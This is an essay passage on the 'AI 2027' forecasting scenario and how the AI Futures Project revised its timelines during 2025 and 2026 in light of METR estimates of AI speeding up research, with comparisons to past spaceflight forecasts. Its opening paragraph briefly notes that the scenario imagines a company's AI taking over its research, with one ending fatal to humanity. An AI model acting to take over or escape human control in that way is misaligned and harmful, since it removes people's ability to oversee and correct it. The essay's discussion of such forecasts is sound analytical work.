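In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. It describes month by month how a fictional company, OpenBrain, hands its research over to its own AI, and it has two endings, one of which is fatal to humanity. The events will almost certainly not all happen in the months given, but readers can separately judge the claim underlying the plot, that AI could take over the work of AI researchers in about 2027.

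The AI Futures Project has published its errors and changes of mind. In a discussion of how the scenario had fared in 2025, it admitted that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers at the start of that year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's middle estimate for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed their dates only slightly but described "huge weaknesses" in their earlier method.

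The METR report changed their forecast much more. On 10 November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The figure is roughly what METR's two estimates give:

$$1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 1.7$$

That is five months ahead of the story. The update's forecasters all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

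Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up this large by November. A model that misses so badly is a poor guide to what comes next. Its forecast was too slow, whereas most forecasts of crewed spaceflight after 1970 were too fast. The forecasters also tried several simpler methods, which gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them rely on figures from a single company. If METR's lowest estimate of 1.1 is right, the same formula gives a speed-up of only 8 per cent.

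Opinion in the field has been just as changeable. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how in early 2025 experts expected transformative AI soon, later that year they became doubtful, and in 2026 they changed their minds again. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026) reports that many people revised their forecasts after METR's findings, but it also devotes a section to the sceptics.

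The *AI 2027* forecasts are easier to check than Heinlein's list for 2000 because they have dates, probabilities and defined milestones. Their story form also gives critics plenty of details to check, as Verne's figures did for Oberth, but a debate about whether the story is right can leave out every other possible future.

Lifland and colleagues make their forecast on the condition that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, but they also urge companies and governments to slow it. If companies and governments do so, the forecast may never be tested, just as the Mars landing that Nixon's advisers thought possible was never tested.
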